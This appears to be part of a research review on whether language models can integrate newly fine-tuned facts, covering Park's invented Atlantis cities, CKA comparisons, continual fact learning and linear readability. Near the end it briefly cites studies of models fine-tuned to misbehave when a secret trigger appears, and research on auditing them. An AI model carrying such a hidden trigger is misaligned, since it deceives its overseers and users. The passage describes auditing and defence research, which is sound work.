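In the biography experiments, models with the same architecture memorised the same attributes, but only those trained on varied text linked them all to the person's name. Researchers found attributes at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL and other models trained on web text, which repeats well-known facts in many wordings and orders. These findings about storage may therefore depend on that variety as much as on the transformer architecture, and may not hold for a fact that appeared in only one document.

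## Do newly added entities join the space the model has learned?

If the geometric view is right, a model trained on one kind of question about a new town should be able to answer other kinds too. Integration is how well a model can use a new fact or entity in tasks it wasn't trained on. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested this by adding invented cities to a small model that had already formed a map of real ones.

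### A map learned from geometry puzzles

Park used 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The model sees each city only as a random code, such as c_0865, and never sees any coordinates. It trains on solved puzzles such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", where ten units equal one degree on a flat map. There are seven kinds of puzzle:

| Task | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are |
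| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another |
| Angle | The angle formed by three cities |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities |
| Perimeter | The length of the outline joining several cities |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the area enclosed by several others |
| Crossing | Whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others |

Park trained six-layer transformers from scratch, with a million examples of each task. In the model that learned all seven tasks, the cities' vectors formed a recognisable world map. Park could see the map by plotting the directions in which the vectors varied most, without training a probe on coordinates. The map is less surprising than the geometry in the path-star graphs, because the answers in every task depend on the cities' coordinates.

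Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in other ways. The distance task produced long threads, the angle task produced a sheet, and the compass direction task produced separate clusters. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates in most of these models. The exception was the crossing task, which the model couldn't learn alone but did learn when Park paired it with any other task.

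### Comparing two maps

Park used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar two models' maps were. CKA compares how similar each pair of cities is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

Let each row of the matrix $X$ be a city's vector in one model, and each row of $Y$ the same city's vector in the other, after subtracting the average vector. Then $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ contain the dot products between all pairs of cities, and

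$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

where $\langle K, L\rangle$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a map or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the score.

Stretching a map in one direction does change it. Suppose that three models represent four cities at the corners of a rectangle:

| Model | East–west coordinate | North–south coordinate | CKA with model A |
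|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 or −2 | 1 or −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 or −1 | 2 or −2 | 0.47 |
| C | 2 or −2 | Missing | 0.97 |

Model B scores only 0.47, even though it contains the same information as model A and a linear probe could read both coordinates perfectly. Model C scores 0.97 despite containing no north-south information. This happens because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most.

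The same problem occurs in real networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which CKA stayed high even when removing some directions lowered a model's accuracy by more than 15 percent. In another, researchers set CKA to values they had chosen in advance while hardly changing what the models did. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) also found that CKA was a poor guide to how models perform on unfamiliar kinds of data.

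Excluding the crossing task, CKA between Park's single-task models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48. The distance models were the least similar to the rest. When Park trained each model on two tasks, CKA between different models was always above 0.84, even if they had no task in common. Training on more than one task evidently led the models towards similar maps.

### Adding Atlantis

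Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 puzzles from one task, each with at least one Atlantis city. To limit forgetting, Park also included 20,000 of the original puzzles in the training data, plus 256 puzzles without Atlantis from each task so that the model would keep answering all seven kinds.

Learning the 100 new entities didn't require the model to change any of its old answers, whereas the edits that shattered the rings in Nishi and colleagues' model contradicted what that model knew. A model with one shared map of entities would only have to add 100 points to it.

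Park scored the results from 0, for no improvement on Atlantis, to about 1, for answers as good as those about the original cities. For numerical answers, the score depends on the ratio between errors. If the error for Atlantis starts at 1,000 and the error for the original cities is 10, reducing the Atlantis error to 100 gives a score of 0.5.

Training on angles improved the model's answers about Atlantis in all the other tasks. Training on distances helped only with distances.

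A lack of information doesn't explain this difference. On average, each Atlantis city appeared in at least 1,000 distance puzzles, and the distances to three known cities fix a point on a flat map if the three aren't on one line. The model probably didn't just memorise the distances either, because the training data could cover at most a fifth of the 507,500 possible pairs of an Atlantis city and a real one. To answer questions about the other pairs, the model had to work out something like a position for each new city, but it couldn't use that position in the other tasks.

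Park also fine-tuned the model on all 21 possible pairs of tasks. One might expect each mixture to do as well on a given task as the better of its two parts:

$$\mathrm{Imp}_i(D_j \cup D_k) = \max\big(\mathrm{Imp}_i(D_j),\ \mathrm{Imp}_i(D_k)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Imp}_i(D_j)$ is the improvement on task $i$ after training on data from task $j$. The mixtures that consistently fell short of this all included distances. They contained the full data for both tasks, so adding distance puzzles made the model worse at using what it could learn from the other puzzles. Park found the same pattern in a model with about four times as many parameters.

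Similarity between the single-task models partly predicted these results. When the models for two tasks had higher CKA, fine-tuning the seven-task model on one of those tasks tended to help more with the other. Park finds this puzzling, because the seven-task model appeared to use one map for everything. Another possible predictor is how well the model's existing facts can be read out linearly.

### Cities off the map

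Park trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the original cities and applied it to the new Atlantis cities to find where the model represented them. When the model had been trained on angles and compass directions, the probe placed the Atlantis cities fairly close to their true positions. When the model had been trained on distances and perimeters, the probe failed completely. Across the mixtures of training tasks, the errors were nearly ten times larger when the data included distances. The plain-language summary of *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* describes the badly placed cities as being in a "disconnected corner" where the model can't use them.

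As a control, Park trained another model with Atlantis included from the start. The probe located the Atlantis cities in this model as accurately as any others, so their position in an empty ocean wasn't the problem. But this model's training data included Atlantis in all seven tasks, while the fine-tuning data for the other models included it in only one or two. Training a model with Atlantis from the start, but only in distance puzzles, would help show whether the timing or the choice of tasks caused the failure.

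Park's explanation is that fine-tuning can store new entities in "hidden spaces". Each city's vector has 256 numbers, far more than a flat map needs. Training on distances might change parts of the vector that the model uses for distances but that the probe and the other tasks don't use. Park calls a task divergent if models trained on it alone have low CKA with models trained on other tasks. On this account, a model can use one shared map to answer questions about known cities, while training on a divergent task puts new cities elsewhere.

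The failed probe fits this explanation, but it only shows that the positions aren't stored in the same form as those of the original cities. Activation patching would test the explanation more directly. Researchers could take an Atlantis city's vector from the model trained on Atlantis from the start, convert it to the fine-tuned model's coordinates using the cities both models share, and insert it into the fine-tuned model. If that model could then use the city in all seven tasks, its own vector for the city was probably in the wrong place.

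Park describes the evidence as correlational and doesn't claim that raising a task's CKA would make new cities easier to integrate. Distance was also the only divergent task, so some other peculiarity of that task could explain the results. Calculating distances can't be the whole cause, since a perimeter is a sum of distances and the perimeter task wasn't divergent.

These were also very small models that learned only geometry. Researchers could run a similar test in a language model by fine-tuning Llama 2 on texts that locate an invented town only by its distances from real towns, then applying Gurnee and Tegmark's latitude and longitude probe to the invented town's name. They could repeat this with texts that give only directions.

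### Learning from the prompt or from fine-tuning

Studies of larger models have compared how well they use new facts, but have not located those facts on a map. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same invented facts either by fine-tuning the model on them or by putting them in its prompt.

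They began with Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. The model saw the facts about a celebrity only with the name first, then had to pick the right name out of four from a description. With all the facts in the prompt, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost always wrong, though before fine-tuning it had done about as well as chance. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been trained to produce after descriptions, which belonged to other celebrities. Training had made the model worse at a related task, as it had with the distance puzzles in Park's mixtures.

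Fine-tuning worked better when the facts were connected. Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes", and described this world in 2,200 short articles. A model fine-tuned on the articles could now reverse some of the facts, though still not as well as a model that had the articles in its prompt. The researchers suggest that related facts provide another way to reach the answer. For example, the fact that eagles have wings helps connect them with birds, even when no text states the relation in the required direction. Overlap between facts also seemed to encourage a geometry in Reddy and colleagues' graphs.

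Lampinen and colleagues' hardest test is also the most like adding a new town. For some categories, the training data gave only the parent category, and the model had to infer everything else. For example, if gruds are abmes and abmes are warm-blooded, then gruds are warm-blooded too. In a well-organised space, placing gruds near other abmes might be enough for the model to infer this. This was very difficult for fine-tuned models, and putting the articles in the prompt helped little, so the difficulty isn't specific to storing facts in weights. The rest of the hierarchy was also new to the model, so this test doesn't show how a new entity would fit into a space learned during pretraining.

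Lampinen and colleagues found that it often helped to have a model write out the consequences of the facts before fine-tuning. With the training texts in its prompt, the model produced paraphrases, reversals and conclusions that combined several documents, and the researchers added these to the fine-tuning data. In many cases, the fine-tuned model did better than the one that had the original facts in its prompt. This method makes new facts more useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence of integration, because the model may have trained on some of the inferences it was tested on.

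These results come from one model, and the researchers warn that invented words may make the tasks harder. For the largest datasets, they put only about an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents partly repeated one another and very long prompts caused interference.

Fine-tuning may generalise less well than learning from the prompt because it removes distinctions that the training task doesn't need. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, taught Llama 3 8B to sort pairs of numbers into two classes with made-up names, either by fine-tuning it or by putting examples in the prompt. The two methods led to similar accuracy. But in the fine-tuned model, the vectors from the middle layers onwards had collapsed into two opposite groups, one for each class. When the model learned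 from the prompt, the vectors kept much more information about the individual numbers. If something similar happens with facts, training on one kind of question could discard information needed for others. However, a task with only two answers encourages this collapse much more than learning about thousands of people would, and training a small adapter instead of the whole model reduced it.

### Adding one fact after another

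Park added all the Atlantis cities at once. A model that kept learning after its release would have to add facts repeatedly without losing earlier ones. O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, studied this using Qwen3-4B and made-up facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C."

O'Neill compared training on little more than the bare statement of a fact with training on 24 varied texts, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and worked-out consequences. After learning a single fact from the bare statement, the model could repeat it 97 percent of the time. But it correctly answered only 40 percent of questions that combined the fact with general knowledge, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen without melting. Varied texts raised this to 60 percent, and putting the fact in the prompt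 raised it to 83 percent.

O'Neill then taught the model twenty facts in sequence, training a new adapter for each one and merging it into the model before starting the next. The table shows what remained at the end, over three runs:

| | Bare statements | Varied texts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about earlier facts answered correctly | 1% | 46% |
| Facts for which the model failed every question | 54 | 3 |
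| Wrong answers about those facts that included a later fact | 69% | 1% |
| Questions answered correctly with the facts back in the prompt | 14% | 77–80% |

The failures after bare-statement training were partly due to general damage. The model could hardly use the facts even when they were in its prompt, and its score on unrelated tests had fallen from about 80 percent to between 3 and 37 percent. With an eighth of the training steps per fact, it still scored 54 percent on unrelated tests, but its retention of the earlier facts was only 6 percent, so general damage doesn't explain all of the forgetting.

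O'Neill also tested whether training had erased the forgotten facts. For each original sentence $s$, the retained share of its gain in log-probability is

$$R = \frac{\log p_{\text{end}}(s) - \log p_{\text{before}}(s)}{\log p_{\text{after}}(s) - \log p_{\text{before}}(s)}$$

where "before" and "after" refer to training on that sentence, and "end" is after all twenty facts. A value of 0 means that the gain has disappeared. For facts that failed every question, the typical value was 57 percent after bare-statement training and 67 percent after varied training, once O'Neill had subtracted the gain that similar sentences received without any training of their own.

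O'Neill concludes that the facts were still stored and that later training had redirected the questions to newer facts. The answers that mixed in later facts support this for bare-statement training. An associative memory could make the same mistake if questions about different facts produced overlapping keys. But the model may give the original sentence a high probability only because it can still complete familiar words, even if it can't use the fact. The estimate for varied training also rests on three forgotten facts.

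O'Neill raised retention by 37.6 points by using varied texts to teach the later facts. How the model had learned the earlier facts had no detectable effect. Retention therefore seems to be high after varied training mainly because each new fact does less damage to the others.

The model had trouble combining even the facts it had learned. O'Neill wrote 47 questions that each required two of the invented facts. The model answered 91 percent correctly with both facts in its prompt, but only 32 percent with both in its weights. When O'Neill asked it to state a fact it had learned, it gave the right content 34 percent of the time, so many of the stored facts were available only when a question led to them.

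A different training method protected the model's general abilities. O'Neill put a fact in the prompt of a frozen copy of the original model, then trained the updated model to match the copy's probabilities without the fact in its own prompt. After twenty facts, the model performed about as well as before on unrelated tests, but it correctly answered only 54 percent of questions about earlier facts. When O'Neill used varied texts to teach a hundred facts from another set, accuracy on earlier facts fell, then levelled off at 25 to 28 percent.

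Models also forget earlier facts when they learn new ones in batches. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned four successive batches of 500 facts about different entities. After the last three, the model had kept 31 percent of its recall of the first batch. All the batches used the same template and vocabulary, so the loss came from repeated updating rather than a change of subject.

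In the first version of the paper, O'Neill concluded that the prompt is the reliable place for facts that a model must combine or keep through later training. In the revised version, O'Neill writes more cautiously that forgetting "may be" a loss of access, and lists damage to general abilities as a limitation. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied texts, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent. Its ability to use new facts in its prompt fell less, from 83.3 to 73.9 percent.

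## Which known facts can new learning build on?

In Park's Atlantis experiment and O'Neill's tests with made-up facts, the training data strongly affected how well a model could use what it had just learned. The model's existing knowledge probably matters too, since most new facts concern things it already knows something about. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) investigated which known facts help a model learn new ones.

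They call a fact active if the model can generalize from it as well as recall it, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task. Generalizing here means making an informed guess. For example, the training text might describe a woman who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes her books in French, but never mention her native language. A useful model should guess that she is a native French speaker, even though this doesn't strictly follow.

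### From continents to animals

Mehri and Schütze needed new facts that no model could have learned already but that depended on old ones. They took a relation that maps places to continents and replaced each continent with a random animal name, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on the new relation for some places, such as Paris → crab, without stating that the animals stood for continents. Finally, they tested whether the model would answer "crab" for a place left out of the fine-tuning, such as Munich.

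The training sentences describe an invented novel in which every place has an animal emblem, so they don't contradict anything the model knows about the real world. Each fact appears in four wordings, and the test uses a fifth. After 20 passes through the data, every model gave the right animal for all the places it had trained on, so a wrong answer for Munich can't be due to too little training.

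For each relation, the researchers compared three measures:

- Linear readability, which they call Pre-linearity, is how accurately a linear probe can read the continent from the model's vector at "Paris" before fine-tuning. They subtract the score for always guessing the most common answer.
- Recall is how often the original model, given "Paris is located in", scores "Europe" above the other continents.
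- Generalization is how often the fine-tuned model scores the right animal above the others for places it didn't train on.

The probe first reduces the subject's vector $h$ to 16 numbers:

$$z_k = \frac{v_k^\top (h-\mu)}{\sigma_k}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,16$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector, the $v_k$ are the 16 directions in which the subjects' vectors vary most, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread along each. A linear classifier then predicts the continent from these numbers. The reduction is necessary because some relations have only about 25 fine-tuning subjects, and with thousands of inputs per subject, a linear classifier could fit any labels.

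Mehri and Schütze divide the fine-tuning subjects into ten groups, fit the probe on nine and use it to predict the tenth, repeating this for each group. They choose the layer by a second round of cross-validation within the nine groups, so every prediction is for a subject that wasn't used to fit the probe. They don't train or score the probe on the places used to test the fine-tuned model, so the readability and generalization scores come from different subjects.

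### Readability predicts better than recall

They tested eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations, including company headquarters and the population range of a town. In every model, the relations that were easier to read linearly before fine-tuning also generalized better after it. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92, which means that readability accounted for about 76 to 85 percent of the variation between relations. Recall was a weaker predictor:

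| Predictor of generalization | Correlation alone | With the other predictor held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Readability might also reflect something simpler, such as a relation having few possible answers. Mehri and Schütze therefore controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects and how often the subjects' names occur in Dolma, a public collection of training text. With these held constant, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. The choice of labels also hardly mattered. In the smallest model, replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts, gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93.

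An associative memory illustrates why readability might help. Suppose that, for each place in the training data, fine-tuning only adds the outer product of a label vector and the place's vector. A new place then scores higher for a label the more its vector overlaps with those stored under that label. Let Paris and Rome have the label "crab" and Tokyo and Seoul "zebra". If two cities on the same continent have a dot product of 0.5 and other pairs 0.1, Munich scores 1.0 for "crab" and 0.2 for "zebra". If all the cities' vectors are orthogonal, the memory still returns the right animal for the four stored cities, but Munich scores 0 for both labels. A later layer might still look up that Munich is in Europe, but this wouldn't affect the scores, because nothing in Munich's vector connects it to Paris.

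Real fine-tuning changes all the layers, so a model could learn a second step from "Europe" to "crab" and apply it to whatever continent it recalls. If models mostly did this, recall should have been the better predictor. The results fit better with the idea that fine-tuning attaches the new labels to existing groups among the subjects' vectors.

### Errors that follow the probe

Each animal stands for a continent, so a model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect put Munich in Asia. The fine-tuned models made 37,571 errors on subjects they hadn't trained on. Mehri and Schütze checked whether these errors matched the probe's or the original model's top-ranked answers for the same subject. When several explanations fitted an error, they divided the credit equally.

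| Explanation | Share of errors | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| One of the probe's three highest-ranked answers | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| One of the original model's three highest-ranked answers | 11.5% | 7.3% |

For the last column, they shuffled each fine-tuned model's wrong answers among the questions it got wrong. This keeps any general preference for certain animals but removes the link between each answer and its subject. The probe's share was 12.7 points above this baseline and the original model's share was 4.2 points above it, so the probe predicts something about individual subjects as well as whole relations. But about two thirds of the credit went to other explanations or to none.

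Some of the agreement between the probe and the fine-tuned model may arise because both learned from the same subjects. For this analysis, the researchers fitted the probe on all the fine-tuning subjects, so an unrepresentative sample would bias both in the same way. If all the Asian places in the sample were Japanese cities, for example, both might misplace Riyadh. The original model's answers don't depend on the sample, which puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison. Fitting the probe on a different set of subjects would show how much the shared subjects matter.

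The main correlation has a similar weakness. The probe and the fine-tuned model both learn to sort subjects into the same groups from much the same examples, so we would expect their scores to be related. The result is still informative because fine-tuning can change the whole model and could have used recall, yet its success is predicted well by the score of the probe, a linear classifier on 16 numbers.

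### Is readability the cause?

The four controls suggest that readable relations don't generalize better just because the model recalls them better, because they offer more examples or because their subjects are famous. But two of the controls rely on rough measures. Mehri and Schütze tested recall with a single wording per relation, and controlling for such a noisy measure leaves some of recall's influence in place. They also counted how often each subject occurs, but not how often it occurs together with its answer. Merullo and colleagues had found that the frequency of these pairs predicts how well linear maps work, so frequent pairs could make a relation both readable and easy to build on.

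Names are another possible cause. A person with an Italian name is probably Italian, so a model could learn to give such people the label for Italy without using any stored fact about them. The probe could use the same clue. The researchers dropped two relations about spelling for this reason, but such clues are hard to remove completely. One could estimate their effect by testing the fine-tuned model on invented Italian names.

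Another possibility is that prominence matters, rather than linear readability. The probe uses only the 16 directions in which the subjects differ most, so a relation that is perfectly readable along a minor direction would get a low score. Fine-tuning might make little use of that direction too. Repeating the analysis with more directions, for relations with enough subjects, would help distinguish these explanations.

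To show that readability causes generalization, researchers would have to change readability while keeping recall the same, and find that generalization changes too. One way to try this is CAFT, a method described by MATS, a mentoring program for new AI safety researchers. CAFT removes the directions for chosen concepts from a model's vectors during fine-tuning. In models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour from a narrow task, it reduced harmful responses tenfold without changing the training data. This result concerns behaviour, but researchers could use the same method to remove the continent directions from the places' vectors while a model learns the emblems. It would be good evidence for a causal role if the model still learned Paris → crab and still recalled that Munich is in Europe, but no longer answered "crab" for Munich, and if removing the same number of random directions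 had much less effect.

Researchers could run a cleaner test with small models like those of Ravfogel and colleagues. In that experiment, the facts were linearly readable in models with trainable embeddings but not in models with frozen ones, although both kinds could learn all the facts. Researchers could teach both kinds a relabelled relation and compare the results. They would have to let several subjects share each answer, which the original experiment didn't allow, and use models with more than one layer, so that a model with frozen embeddings had a chance to recall the old answer before relabelling it.

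*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports an experiment on small networks that had learned addition modulo $p$, where numbers return to zero after $p-1$, like hours on a clock. By changing the learning rule, the researchers produced some networks that used a few neurons heavily and others that spread the work over many. They then fine-tuned the networks on new tasks. When the new task kept the sums but relabelled the answers by a fixed permutation, or added 7 to each answer, the networks learned it 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than networks trained from scratch. Neither form of storage had a consistent advantage.

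The form did matter for another operation, which the concentrated networks learned in 640 passes through the data and a new network in 1,410. Much of the concentrated networks' advantage over the spread-out ones came from neurons that addition had left nearly unused, so it was partly due to free space rather than to building on old knowledge. With yet another operation, all the networks that had learned addition were slower than a new one, which shows that earlier learning can slow later learning. These networks only do arithmetic and hold no facts about the world, and the experiment didn't vary linear readability. It does show that researchers can deliberately change the form of a network's knowledge and measure the effect on later learning.

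### A head start for half-known facts

A fact that the model can't recall may still make learning easier. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue of symptoms (for example, ataxia → HP:0001251). Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code if at least one answer was right.

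The model could state only 2.8 percent of the codes at first and learned 71.9 percent within 20 passes through the data. Latent knowledge made a large difference:

| | With latent knowledge | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of passes before the first correct answer | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Codes learned after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |

The more often the model had sampled the right code, the sooner it learned that code. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi estimate that, averaged over training, the model learned codes with latent knowledge at 2.7 times the rate of the others, after accounting for how often the terms and codes appear in medical papers and disease records.

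Part of the reason may be that the model had less left to learn. The catalogue contains 18,961 terms, so learning a code with no prior information takes about 14.2 bits. If the model already gives the right code a probability of 1 in 50, only about 5.6 bits remain. It could therefore learn the code faster even if the code had no connection to anything else in the model.

To test for generalization, the researchers also trained the model on 400 codes from a catalogue of gene functions and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong before. It gave the right code at some point for 22 of these, or 5.8 percent, and did so far more often for codes with latent knowledge. But the codes are essentially arbitrary, so knowing that the code for "mitochondrion" is GO:0005739 doesn't help with the code for "nucleus", whereas knowing the emblem of Paris can help with a question about Munich. The model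 most likely already had some trace of these 22 codes, and fine-tuning made it easier to retrieve, much as training on celebrities' biographies helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models recall facts about other people.

Even this may overstate the gain, because one correct answer after any of the 20 passes was enough to count. A model whose answer varies among several codes will sometimes give the right one, most likely when that code was already among its answers. The researchers counted losses the same way. Of 43 codes in the second catalogue that the model answered correctly at the start, it got 24 wrong at least once during fine-tuning. Latent knowledge had no detectable effect on these losses, but including a code in the training data reduced the rate of loss by about 90 percent.

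This is much weaker evidence for integration than the relabelling experiment. It shows that a model learns a fact faster when it already has traces of that fact, but every test required the model to give the code for a term. To find out whether the new codes had become part of what the model knows about medicine, one would have to ask it a different kind of question, such as which of two codes stands for a problem with movement.

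### Old neurons in new behaviour

If fine-tuning attaches new labels to existing groups, it should mostly reuse parts of the model that formed during pretraining. Shone and Dunlap studied several models that had learned hidden behaviours in fine-tuning, such as misbehaving when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model and found that fine-tuning had reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. The comparison also helped an auditor discover what the models had learned.

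Other work suggests the same. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a fine-tuned model's internal vectors with those of its original version. From the middle layers onwards, the fine-tuned model could still process these vectors and then behaved like the original, so its later layers had evidently kept their old functions. The paper also cites an activation patching study in which fine-tuning strengthened a model's existing mechanism for keeping track of entities instead of replacing it.

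These models had learned behaviours rather than facts, and some had trained on very narrow data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that such narrowly trained models may be a poor guide to broader fine-tuning. Their training leaves strong traces in their internal vectors, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data largely removes these traces. Fine-tuning on a large and varied set of new facts might change neurons differently.

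Even when a new fact depends on neurons the model already used, it may be available for only one kind of question. In Park's experiment, the model learned to answer distance questions about the Atlantis cities, probably with much of the machinery it already used for distances, but it couldn't use those cities in other tasks.

The relabelling experiment would be a good place to look for whether models reuse old knowledge when they learn new facts. Researchers could identify neurons that respond to European places in the original model, then switch them off in the model that has learned the emblems. If the model lost "crab" for Munich, which it hadn't trained on, but kept it for Paris, which it had, it would be using its old knowledge of Europe for Munich and a separately memorised link for Paris.
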